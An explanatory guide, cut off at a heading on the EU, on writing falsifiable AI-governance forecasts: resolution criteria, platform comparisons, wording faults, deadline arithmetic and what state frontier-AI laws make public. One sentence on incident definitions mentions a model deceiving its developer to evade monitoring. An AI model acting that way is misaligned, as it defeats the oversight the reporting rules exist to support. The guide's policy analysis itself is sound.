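# How to make and score falsifiable forecasts about AI governance

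## What a falsifiable forecast about AI governance is

A falsifiable forecast about AI governance is a prediction about how governments or AI companies will control the technology, worded so that anyone can check by a fixed date whether it came true. The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that a scientific statement must rule out some possible observation. Much of what people say about the future of AI rules nothing out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

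The claim "Washington will get serious about AI" isn't falsifiable, because it doesn't specify what has to happen or by when. Whoever made it could count a strict licensing law as confirmation, but also forty hearings that produce no law, or an executive order overriding state AI laws. If two years pass without any of these, they can say that Washington hasn't got serious yet. The claim also gives no probability, so a listener can't tell whether the speaker would bet on it at even odds or at twenty to one.

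In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the bill would require AI developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. In August 2026, a forecaster could have made this falsifiable forecast: "Congress will pass the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the president will sign it before 1 January 2027. Probability: 3%." (The 3% is invented for illustration.) The forecast includes actors, an act, a date and a probability, and anyone can check the outcome on 1 January 2027.

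A precise forecast covers only part of a larger question. If Congress passed a different, tougher AI bill, Washington would have got serious about AI, but the forecast would still resolve No. Someone who cares about the larger question needs several narrow forecasts to cover it.

The date is the part of a forecast that people most like to leave out. In 2018 the State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. A year later it had not, and the report counted the prediction as a miss. Its rule is that a forecast must be able to turn out wrong by a set date. By 2022 chips were central to American export controls, so without a deadline the report could have claimed a success for a forecast that would have misled anyone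 planning for 2019.

### The parts of a forecast question

Forecasters usually phrase their predictions as questions. A *forecast question* asks about a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Those rules, called the *resolution criteria*, define what counts as Yes, what counts as No, and which sources to use. *Resolution* is the decision on the answer, and the *resolver* is the person, panel or program that applies the criteria.

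A real example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes...*, a question about AI regulation with a deadline of 1 January 2026. It could resolve Yes only if both chambers of Congress passed a bill and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. The bill had to mention AI explicitly, impose binding requirements such as mandatory standards or prohibited uses, and go beyond general technology law. Executive orders, research funding, study committees and a bare definition of AI did not count. The initiative's staff were the resolver and would decide any case these rules did not cover according to the "spirit" of "substantive regulation". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives them sole discretion over the correct answer. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and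 no qualifying law passed.

The forecasting platform Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. They need this much detail because two people can otherwise read a question carefully and come away with different ideas of what it means. One of them will then get a bad score through no fault of their own, and an onlooker will learn very little from their combined forecast. Murphy and colleagues point out that loose wording also lets forecasters who disagree each claim afterwards to have been more accurate. Even careful wording can be misread. The same researchers had to drop one of their own questions, on AI use during school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it.

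Good criteria rest on *public observables*, facts that any outsider can check in a published source, such as a signed law or the text of a company's safety policy. A clear event is not enough if no published source reports it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecast questions and hired an expert forecaster to resolve a random hundred by hand. The expert judged that three should be *voided*, meaning cancelled with no score for anyone. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources that the criteria allowed did not publish the required figures for the other two. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically voided about 8% of its questions.

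A forecast should also be quick to check. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, staff reject any question that would take more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they think it is important enough to justify the work.

### Why one miss does not refute a 70% forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a state legislature will pass an AI bill by the end of June, and it doesn't pass one. The question was worded clearly enough that everybody agrees the answer is No. But a single event can only disprove a forecast of 0% or 100%. This forecaster allowed a 30% chance that no bill would pass, so the miss is only weak evidence of whether 70% was sensible.

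Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts, because each question has only one outcome, Yes or No. Bosse and colleagues note that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one requires outcomes across many questions. Suppose a forecaster always answers 70% on events that actually happen 60% of the time. Over twenty questions, the forecaster expects fourteen Yes answers and gets about twelve, but luck alone commonly moves the count by two in either direction, so the error is hard to detect. Over a hundred questions, the forecaster expects seventy and gets about sixty. Luck commonly moves that count by about five, so the error starts to show.

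Large errors in a forecaster's probabilities show up after fewer forecasts than small ones. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the chance that three or fewer happen is about 1%. A forecaster who gave each event 70% and saw so few happen probably got the probabilities wrong.

Independent forecasts are hard to get in this field, though. A single federal statute overriding state AI laws could settle a dozen forecasts about those laws at once, and the dozen would then test a forecaster's judgment little better than one would. Falsifiability therefore depends partly on wording each forecast so that an event could contradict the forecaster's expectation, and partly on having a long and varied series of forecasts, so that the stated probabilities can be checked against how often the events happen.

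### What counts as AI governance

AI governance here means the public and private decisions that constrain how people build and use AI. They include laws as well as executive orders, which don't need a vote in Congress. The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* describes an order the White House issued on 11 December 2025, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in federal court. Regulators decide whom to investigate, what fines to impose and which rules to write. International agreements range from binding treaties to the voluntary commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

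Companies belong on the list too. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It also decides whether to release a finished model, delay it or keep it in-house, and that decision can matter as much as a statute.

Forecasts about some of these events are easier to word than others, as the older entries in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* show. A 2023 entry predicted that the US Federal Trade Commission or Britain's Competition and Markets Authority would investigate the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI on competition grounds. Naming the agencies and the deal left little to argue about, and the report scored the forecast as a hit when both agencies opened inquiries. Another 2023 entry predicted "limited progress on global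 AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". The report scored that as a hit too, but readers might disagree about whether a treaty with no means of enforcement would count as more than limited progress. A 2019 entry predicted that at least one major AI company would make "a substantial change" to its governance model. The report scored it as a miss, "business as usual", but nobody had written down beforehand what a substantial change would be.

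### Where people make these forecasts

Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its *Regulation of AI* series (2023) has 70 questions, most of them about what the US government might do.

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Fortune (2026) ranks Polymarket and its rival Kalshi as the two biggest prediction markets. In March 2026 Polymarket rewrote its rules to bar users from trading where they might hold confidential information, which matters for anyone who works at an AI company or a regulator. Manifold works in a similar way but with play money, and its users write most of the questions. Prices on different sites can be compared only if the questions are comparable. In early June 2026 Polymarket's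 traders gave a 9% chance to the event in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that tracks the market's price. A few weeks earlier, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had stood at 26%, but that question also counted an executive order.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the research organisation RAND, pools forecasts from RAND's analysts and outside volunteers. RAND (2025) describes its purpose as informing policy decisions, and many of its questions begin as requests from researchers and the policymakers they support.

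The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. It launched with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy groups, and the institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. LEAP is mostly about what AI will be able to do and how far it will spread. It covers government less often, although the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* mentions a recent survey wave on security and geopolitics.

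Some authors publish a list of predictions every year and grade it themselves. The State of AI Report has done this since 2018, with about ten predictions a year. It doesn't attach probabilities to them, so its record can show how often the writers were right but not whether they were as confident as they should have been. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded predictions from a scenario they had helped write, mainly those about the pace of AI progress.

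### Why AI governance is harder than elections or benchmarks

Forecasters of AI governance have much less to work with than forecasters of elections or AI benchmarks. An election has a fixed date, an official count, opinion polls and many earlier elections to learn from, and a benchmark gives a number.

Few of the events that AI governance forecasters care about have ever happened. As of its May update, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective tracker of federal AI legislation listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Nobody can calculate a useful base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened before) from one case. Research on when artificial general intelligence will arrive has the same problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*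 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among that field's main weaknesses. The shortage is specific to AI, however. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated from the general news, 337 concerned regulatory and policy actions, all with deadlines inside a single quarter. Forecasters can use base rates from regulation and policy in general if they are willing to assume that AI bills behave like other bills.

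The legal terms are in dispute as well. The legal scholar Barak Orbach has called regulation "one of the most misunderstood concepts in modern legal thinking". Steptoe lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act as AI legislation, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's staff wrote in background notes that it addresses the publication of content and does not directly regulate AI systems. Both descriptions are reasonable. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from "regulating" AI, but the proposal did not define that word, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains.

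Courts and agencies can also move too slowly for a forecast's deadline. The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order within two months, in December, but it relied on lawsuits rather than a ban, and by October 2026 the Supreme Court had not ruled. The report graded its prediction as partial, having warned that "litigation clocks are unkind to twelve-month predictions." The Manifold market *Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation* was supposed to resolve Yes or No according to that grade. Its rules had a fallback in case no grade appeared but no provision for a partial.

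Secrecy makes all of this worse, since regulators and companies never publish much of what they decide.

It is hard to say how much these obstacles reduce forecasters' accuracy. In July 2026 the State of AI Report reviewed its predictions from 2018 to 2024 and concluded that it had been better at anticipating the technology and its builders than at anticipating dealmakers and governments. Its breakdown by category supports this only weakly. If a partially correct prediction counts as half a hit, the report scored 38% on geopolitics but 67% on policy, slightly above its 63% on research. The combined score for policy and geopolitics is 55%, but it rests on ten predictions, so changing one verdict from a miss to a hit would raise it by ten points.

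## Writing a forecast that can be settled by a fixed date

A question about AI governance often starts as a vague worry, for example that the US government will begin vetting AI models before companies release them. To turn that worry into a question a resolver can settle, the writer has to specify who must act, what they must do, which AI systems it must affect, how much is enough, and the deadline. The writer also has to name the source the resolver will use, list what doesn't count, say how to treat events that almost count, and choose someone to settle anything the text doesn't cover.

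### The parts of a question

"The US government" is a poor choice of actor in a forecast. Congress, the president, a federal agency and a court can each impose something on an AI company, and forecasters would give each very different odds of doing so. Some readers will also wonder whether a state government counts.

Verbs such as "regulate", "restrict" and "adopt" are also ambiguous. The act could be a statute, an executive order, an agency rule, a directive to a single company or a voluntary agreement. For a statute, weeks or months can separate passage by Congress, the president's signature and the date the law takes effect. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is a market on whether a federal law overriding state AI rules will "pass by the end of this Congress". The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, so Congress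 could pass one on 30 December and the president could sign it on 8 January. The rules don't specify how the market would then resolve.

The object of the question is the set of AI systems that the act must affect. Some writers name a model as a yardstick, which gives readers a concrete picture. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* covers models whose hacking or biological capabilities are "similar to or exceeding" those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. But Congress would more likely define its targets by computing power or company revenue, and someone would then have to judge whether that definition covers the models the question describes. Metaculus's question on a US AI safety law, which Manifold reproduces, avoids this problem by requiring only that the rule apply because of a model's general capability, however the government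 measures it.

The threshold sets how much must happen for the forecast to come true. Metaculus asks for "at least one new AI safety requirement on any private entity", so one reporting duty for one company would be enough. A writer who means a bigger change should specify a number, such as how many companies the rule must bind.

A deadline needs an hour and a time zone. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page listed its question on AI legislation as ending at 05:00 UTC on 1 January 2026, which is midnight in Washington. Polymarket's question on an AI safety bill runs until 11:59 pm Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Manifold's question on Mythos-class models ends at 11:59 pm UTC the same day, which is 6:59 pm in Washington. If the president signed a qualifying bill at 8 pm Washington time that day, it would count on Polymarket but not on Manifold.

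Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* contract names Congress.gov, run by the Library of Congress, as the deciding source, and revisions made to the site after the contract expires don't count. Polymarket also prefers official federal sources but accepts "a consensus of credible reporting", so people could argue about which outlets are credible. Congress.gov works well for questions about statutes but would be useless for a question about a letter from an agency to a company.

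Exclusions rule out whole categories, such as state laws or research funding. Near misses are particular events that the writer can see coming, and the easiest way to find them is to go through the bills and draft orders already in the news. Manifold's preemption question has carefully chosen examples. A law that penalised states for regulating AI would count even if it didn't forbid them to. So would a bill by Senator Lummis with a narrow clause on state enforcement, which the question's creator cited by page and line. A federal law that displaced state rules merely by contradicting them would not count. The creator didn't mention executive orders until a trader asked about them, and ruled them out in November 2025, about three weeks before Trump signed the December order against state AI laws. The ruling came in time to prevent a dispute, but people who had traded earlier may have understood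 the question differently.

Forecasters should know beforehand who will rule on a question. On Manifold, the question's author usually does, and RAND's questions are decided by the staff of its forecasting initiative. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, suggests a "resolution council" to give a subjective verdict when no source settles the question.

An invented question shows how the parts fit together:

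> Between 1 January 2027 and 11:59 pm Washington time on 31 December 2027, will a federal statute, final agency rule, executive order or agency directive legally require at least one company to submit a general-purpose AI model to a US government body for safety testing before the model's first public release? The duty must be in force by the deadline, but testing need not have begun. State laws, voluntary agreements, informal requests and conditions on government purchasing do not count. A duty that the government later withdraws or a court later suspends still counts if it was in force for at least one full day. Evidence of the duty must come from Congress.gov, the Federal Register or a public statement by the agency or company or, failing those, from reports by two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg. If these rules do not settle a case, three people named in advance decide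 by majority vote.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick check for a forecast's wording, called the clairvoyance test. It involves a hypothetical person who knows every future fact, including every statute and private phone call, but can't read the writer's mind. The wording passes if that person could answer the question without asking what the writer meant.

Manifold's question *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced AI systems* fails the clairvoyant test. Its rules define a heavy restriction as one that effectively prevents "widespread commercial use", for example through "operational bans in key sectors". A clairvoyant who knew that a country would forbid chatbots in its courts and schools would still have to ask whether those are key sectors. Traders put the probability at 32% in May 2026, but that figure reflects both what they expected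 governments to do and what they expected the question's author to accept.

The invented question above also needs more work. A clairvoyant would want to know whether a security review of a model's hacking skills counts as "safety testing", which matters because officials have lately cared about hacking more than anything else.

A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be impossible to settle. For example, a clairvoyant would know whether a company's board had secretly voted to delay a model, but the person resolving the question would not.

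### Six ways a question goes wrong

In 2019 a group of forecasters published a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with a list of six faults they had found in their own and other people's questions. All six also occur in questions about governance.

The phrase "key sectors" is ambiguous. The same problem affected *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI* (Barnett, 2023), a Metaculus question about the probability that the government would put on an AI catastrophe within 30 years. A government has thousands of officials and no single opinion. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2025, and its 22 forecasters got no score.

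A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover something that could well happen. Polymarket's market resolves Yes if a suitable bill "is signed into federal law", according to the rules on ClearMarket, but a bill passed over a presidential veto becomes law without a signature. RAND's wording covers an override explicitly, and Kalshi's covers it by asking about bills that "have become law". The gap matters more for 2027 than for 2026. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

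A resolution is spurious when an event meets the wording of a question but not its purpose. For the market "U.S. enacts AI safety bill", Polymarket accepts a requirement for human oversight of AI systems as a qualifying provision. If the annual defence bill contained a clause requiring an officer to approve the output of some targeting software, a strict reader could resolve the market as Yes. People who had used the price to judge whether Congress would regulate frontier developers would have learned nothing about that.

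A question has a trivial pathway when its answer depends mostly on something irrelevant. For example, the answer to "Will a Senate committee hold a hearing on frontier AI in October 2026?" would depend largely on the Senate's calendar, because senators spend most of October in an election year campaigning at home. The question fails governance researcher Allan Dafoe's test of a good indicator, which is that it should be likely when the important event is near and unlikely otherwise.

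A threshold is poorly chosen if it makes the answer obvious. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. After it passed, "Will at least one state require such audits by the end of 2026?" was hardly worth asking, and forecasts for "Will at least twenty?" would have been near zero. A threshold of two or three states would have revealed more about how forecasters differed.

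The last fault is that a question can give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a prediction market asks whether Congress will ban prediction markets before 2028. If Congress does, the site may have to close and refund its users, and people who correctly bought Yes would then not collect their winnings. The price of Yes will therefore be lower than the probability traders assign to a ban. Questions about disasters that would leave nobody to pay the winners have the same fault.

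### Will the US adopt an AI safety law?

Forecasts on several platforms of whether the US will adopt an AI safety law have ranged from 1% to 37%, partly because the platforms worded the question differently. The table includes Kalshi's version of the question, which Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces.

| Question | Does an executive order count? | What the measure must do | Deadline | Probability of Yes |
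|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | No | Create binding requirements specific to AI | Before 1 January 2026 | 1% at close (resolved No) |
| Polymarket, on ClearMarket | No | Ban AI systems, limit their training or uses, or require human oversight | 31 December 2026 | 9% (3 June 2026) |
| Metaculus | Yes | Impose a safety requirement because of a model's general capability | Before 1 January 2027 | 21% (late July 2026) |
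| Manifold, copying Metaculus | Yes | Same as Metaculus | Same as Metaculus | 37% (early January 2026), 26% (May 2026) |
| Manifold, on Mythos-class models | No, but a final agency rule does | Impose mandatory requirements, testing or licensing on these models | 31 December 2026 | 35% (mid-June 2026) |
| Kalshi, on Solflare | No | Ban or restrict products that use large language models, or trade in them | 1 January 2027 | 32% (March 2026) |

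RAND's 1% is a forecast for a different year, so it may not be the outlier it appears to be. The other five questions stay open until the end of December 2026.

Every version requires a legally binding measure. The main difference seems to be whether an executive order can count, but the versions also differ on which laws count. If Congress required frontier developers to report serious incidents to the government, the law would include a requirement on Metaculus's list but none of the provisions on Polymarket's. A ban on AI systems offering psychotherapy would fit Polymarket's rules, which count limits on what people may use AI for, but Metaculus excludes any rule aimed at "a specific application, audience, or content category". A forecaster could therefore give either of these two the higher probability without being inconsistent. Kalshi's version would also resolve Yes if a law restricted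 Americans' use of foreign chatbots, which has little to do with safety.

Forecasters can easily lose track of such details. In May 2026 an automated trading account on Manifold raised its estimate for the Metaculus question from 12% to 45%, partly because of progress on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on age checks and safety disclosures for chatbots. The bill's requirements would depend on the kind of product and who uses it, so it probably wouldn't have met the question's criteria.

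Its other, better reason was that the White House was considering an executive order to vet new models before release, and a binding order could have settled the question. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Mintz describes as setting up a voluntary framework for frontier models above a classified threshold. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies could give security agencies early access to their models, but the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. The order met Metaculus's criteria for legal form and subject, but it required nothing of any company. Metaculus lists "Watered down EO reduces likelihood" among the factors behind its forecast.

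A second near miss came on 29 September, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump. The accord was also voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Everett and Gold had already judged that the chance of a law before the midterm elections was almost gone (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

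The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, was the hard case for RAND's wording. Both chambers had already passed the bill when the initiative's staff wrote the question in 2025. A forecaster could have reasonably argued for Yes, since RAND's criteria accept "prohibited uses or applications of technologies" as a binding requirement. The staff ruled out that argument in a background note on the Act, but they should have named the Act in the list of exclusions, where a forecaster who skips the background would see it. Polymarket's market for that year also resolved No, according to Orrery's archived copy, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*

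Wording can't explain all the differences in the table. Manifold's question on Mythos-class models has one of the strictest rules and one of the highest probabilities. Only seven people had traded on it, compared with 820 forecasters on Metaculus, and one of the seven bought No because they put the chance at 15–18%. That trader reasoned that a statute had about a 3% chance in an election year. A final agency rule by December would have needed a published proposal and a period for public comment, and in mid-June the trader could see no proposal. When a narrow question has a higher probability than a broad one, the number of people forecasting is worth checking first.

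### A restriction that came too late to count

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Officials were apparently worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities.

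According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after it was issued, and Fable 5 was back on general release by 1 July.

The order was the most forceful action the US government took against a frontier model that summer, but it settled none of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that it didn't meet its criteria, because both models were already out. It wouldn't count for any of the 2026 questions in the table either, because the department used its existing export-control powers rather than a new statute, executive order or final rule.

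There is a good case that the wording wasn't at fault. The question was about initial release, and the institute applied it as written. Some of the panel had predicted late dates because they thought governments tend to regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Washington had just done what they described, yet counting the order would have scored them as wrong.

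The case against the wording is that the question was meant to show when governments would start deciding which models the public may use, and it failed to do so even though the government had just taken two models off the market. Transformer argues that the order amounted to a licensing regime, since developers now knew they needed the government's permission. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If the administration had acted a couple of weeks earlier, with the same motive and legal power, the question could have resolved Yes.

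The wording was clear but too narrow for the larger issue. Two questions would have been better, one about blocking a model before release and another about restricting it at any time. That would have kept the distinction some of the panel cared about and still recorded the June order.

Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, written after the order, partly does this. It covers both released and unreleased models, and it requires a legal duty, so a company complying with an informal request doesn't count. That requirement mattered in late June, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the government had asked it to. The government intervened before general release, as LEAP's question required, but a request would not satisfy Manifold's.

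The new question has drafting faults too. The line saying that a restriction lifted within 72 hours still counts is in the list of things that don't qualify. Another exclusion refers to export controls as of "[date market created]", a placeholder that the author never filled in. Traders gave the question 40% in June.

### How a deadline changes the probability

Forecasters can also give a spread of dates instead of a probability for a single deadline, as LEAP's panel did in the question about releases. The median expert put the chance of a restriction at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A question with the single deadline of 2030 would have produced only the 50%, and an expert who expected a restriction very soon or not at all could have given the same answer as one who thought it about equally likely in any year.

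A spread also shows how a forecaster should update if nothing happens. If the three medians are treated as one person's view, there is no restriction by 2028 in 75 cases out of 100, and in 25 of those 75 it comes by 2030. If no restriction has come by 2028, the forecast for 2030 should therefore fall from 50% to 33%, unless the forecaster has learned something else in the meantime.

Even here the exact day matters, because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. The experts' 25% works out to a risk of about 11% a year from the time of the survey if the deadline is the end of 2028, and about 17% a year if it is the start.

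The probability for a single deadline should also fall as quiet time passes, because fewer days remain in which the event could happen. The simplest assumption is a constant rate, meaning that the event is equally likely on any day if it hasn't happened already. If the probability over the whole period is *p*, and a fraction *f* of the period remains, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

Suppose an event has a 24% chance of happening within a year, and so a 76% chance of not happening. If it hasn't happened after six months, the chance that it won't happen in the remaining six is the square root of 0.76, or about 0.87, so the forecast should now be about 13%. After nine months without the event, it should be just under 7%, and with one month left, about 2%. A forecaster who leaves the forecast at 24% until December has in effect been raising their estimate of the risk all year.

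The formula helps separate the effect of passing time from a change of mind. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* before 2026 stood at 65% in January 2025, with only 25 forecasters. At a constant rate, that should have fallen to a little over a quarter by September. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows in its list of related questions that it had fallen to 5%, so forecasters had become much more doubtful about Congress. From there, time alone would lower the forecast to about 1% by early December, which matches RAND's crowd forecast on a similar question at that time.

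The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what the probabilities for the 2026 questions should be by now. If nothing has qualified by 5 December, Metaculus's 21% from late July falls to about 4%, and Polymarket's 9% from early June falls to about 1%.

These figures are only a starting point, because governments don't act at a constant rate. Some members of the LEAP panel thought that the first restriction might come from the EU, under powers in its AI Act that took effect in August 2026. The lack of a restriction in June and July was no reason to lower the forecast for that route, since the powers didn't exist yet. For an agency rule, the chance can fall faster than the formula implies. If no proposal has appeared by summer, the chance of a final rule by December is already close to zero. Congress tends to pass a lot in the last weeks of a session, often by attaching smaller measures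 to bills it has to pass anyway, so a forecaster might reasonably stay a little above the formula's figure for a new AI statute until the session ends.

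## What the public can observe about regulators and AI companies

Even a well-worded forecast question with a sensible deadline can't be scored unless someone publishes the answer. In July 2025 the White House launched an AI Action Plan with 103 recommendations. An audit in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found evidence that, by late August 2026, the government had completed seven of them, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. The other 33 were "not publicly verifiable". If someone had written a forecast question about each recommendation, a resolver would have struggled to score about a third of the questions.

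The evidence was best for recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing a document. For example, the Commerce Department reported 78 applications to its AI export programme, but it hadn't named any priority packages by the audit's cutoff. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes its tests of Chinese models, but outsiders can't see whether other agencies use the results. Agencies may have carried out some of the 33 recommendations in private.

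### Bills, rules and court records

Legislatures post each version of a bill and its recorded votes, usually within days. A bill's contents can change while its number stays the same. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of California's frontier AI law, includes a draft that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Someone interested in audits who forecast only whether SB 53 would pass could have scored well while wrongly expecting the law to require them.

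Secondary sources can disagree about simple facts. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, on 27 May 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 29 May, the date the bill tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the bill as enrolled (in its final form). The answer to a question about whether the bill would pass by 28 May would have depended on which source the resolver used, so the criteria should name the legislature's own record.

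A signed law proves that a duty exists, but the duty may start much later and may go unenforced. Publication in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, likewise proves that an agency rule or executive order exists. Executive orders usually appear there within days of being signed, while a rule can take weeks to appear after the agency announces it. An order addressed to a single company, like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June, does not have to appear there.

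Court dockets list the filings in a case. In US federal courts, most filings go online the same day, though judges can seal some of them. A complaint proves only that somebody made an accusation. Attorneys general have to sue to collect the main penalties under the state AI laws, so the first fine under SB 53 should leave a court record. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so there is no point in asking forecasters whether a court will impose a $5 million penalty for one violation.

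Regulators usually announce their fines, partly to deter other companies. They are much less open about investigations and may close one without confirming that it existed. Forecasters can therefore resolve "Will the agency announce a fine?" more reliably than "Is the agency investigating?"

### What three state laws make public

Three state laws impose the main disclosure duties on American frontier developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

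| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Public:** safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| **Public:** report on a new model | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release |
| **Public:** independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
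| **Public:** list of large developers | Not required | Required | Required |
| **State only:** critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **State only:** risks from internal use of models | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
| First summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

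The dates these laws take effect are easy to get wrong. New York's original 2025 bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but S. 8828 replaced it and moved the start to January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). McDermott says transparency reporting in Illinois starts in January 2028, but the statute sets that date for the safety framework and the audits, not for the report on each new model. McDermott's reading may still prove right in practice, because part of that report summarises assessments made under the framework. Forecasters writing a question about Illinois model reports in 2027 should quote the statute and specify which reading applies.

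The incident deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident. Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. In all three states, a company that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a question about whether a named company has filed one may never get an answer.

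Outsiders may see a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. California's comes first. A state webpage, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives its due date as 1 January 2027 and has space for the filing date and a link, which makes the page a convenient source for scoring forecasts. But SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the summary to the legislature and the governor, and doesn't explicitly require it to publish anything. The laws in New York and Illinois don't explicitly require publication either.

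Forecasters should read the definition of a critical safety incident before predicting what the summary will contain. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The summary could therefore list no incidents even if several serious failures had occurred.

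The count can also change for administrative reasons. Each summary covers incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, so a report that arrives in late December may not be counted for another year. California can let companies report under an equivalent federal rule, which need not require them to tell the state. If companies switched, California's count could fall with no change in the number of incidents, though New York would still get copies of their reports.

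### What the EU has to publish

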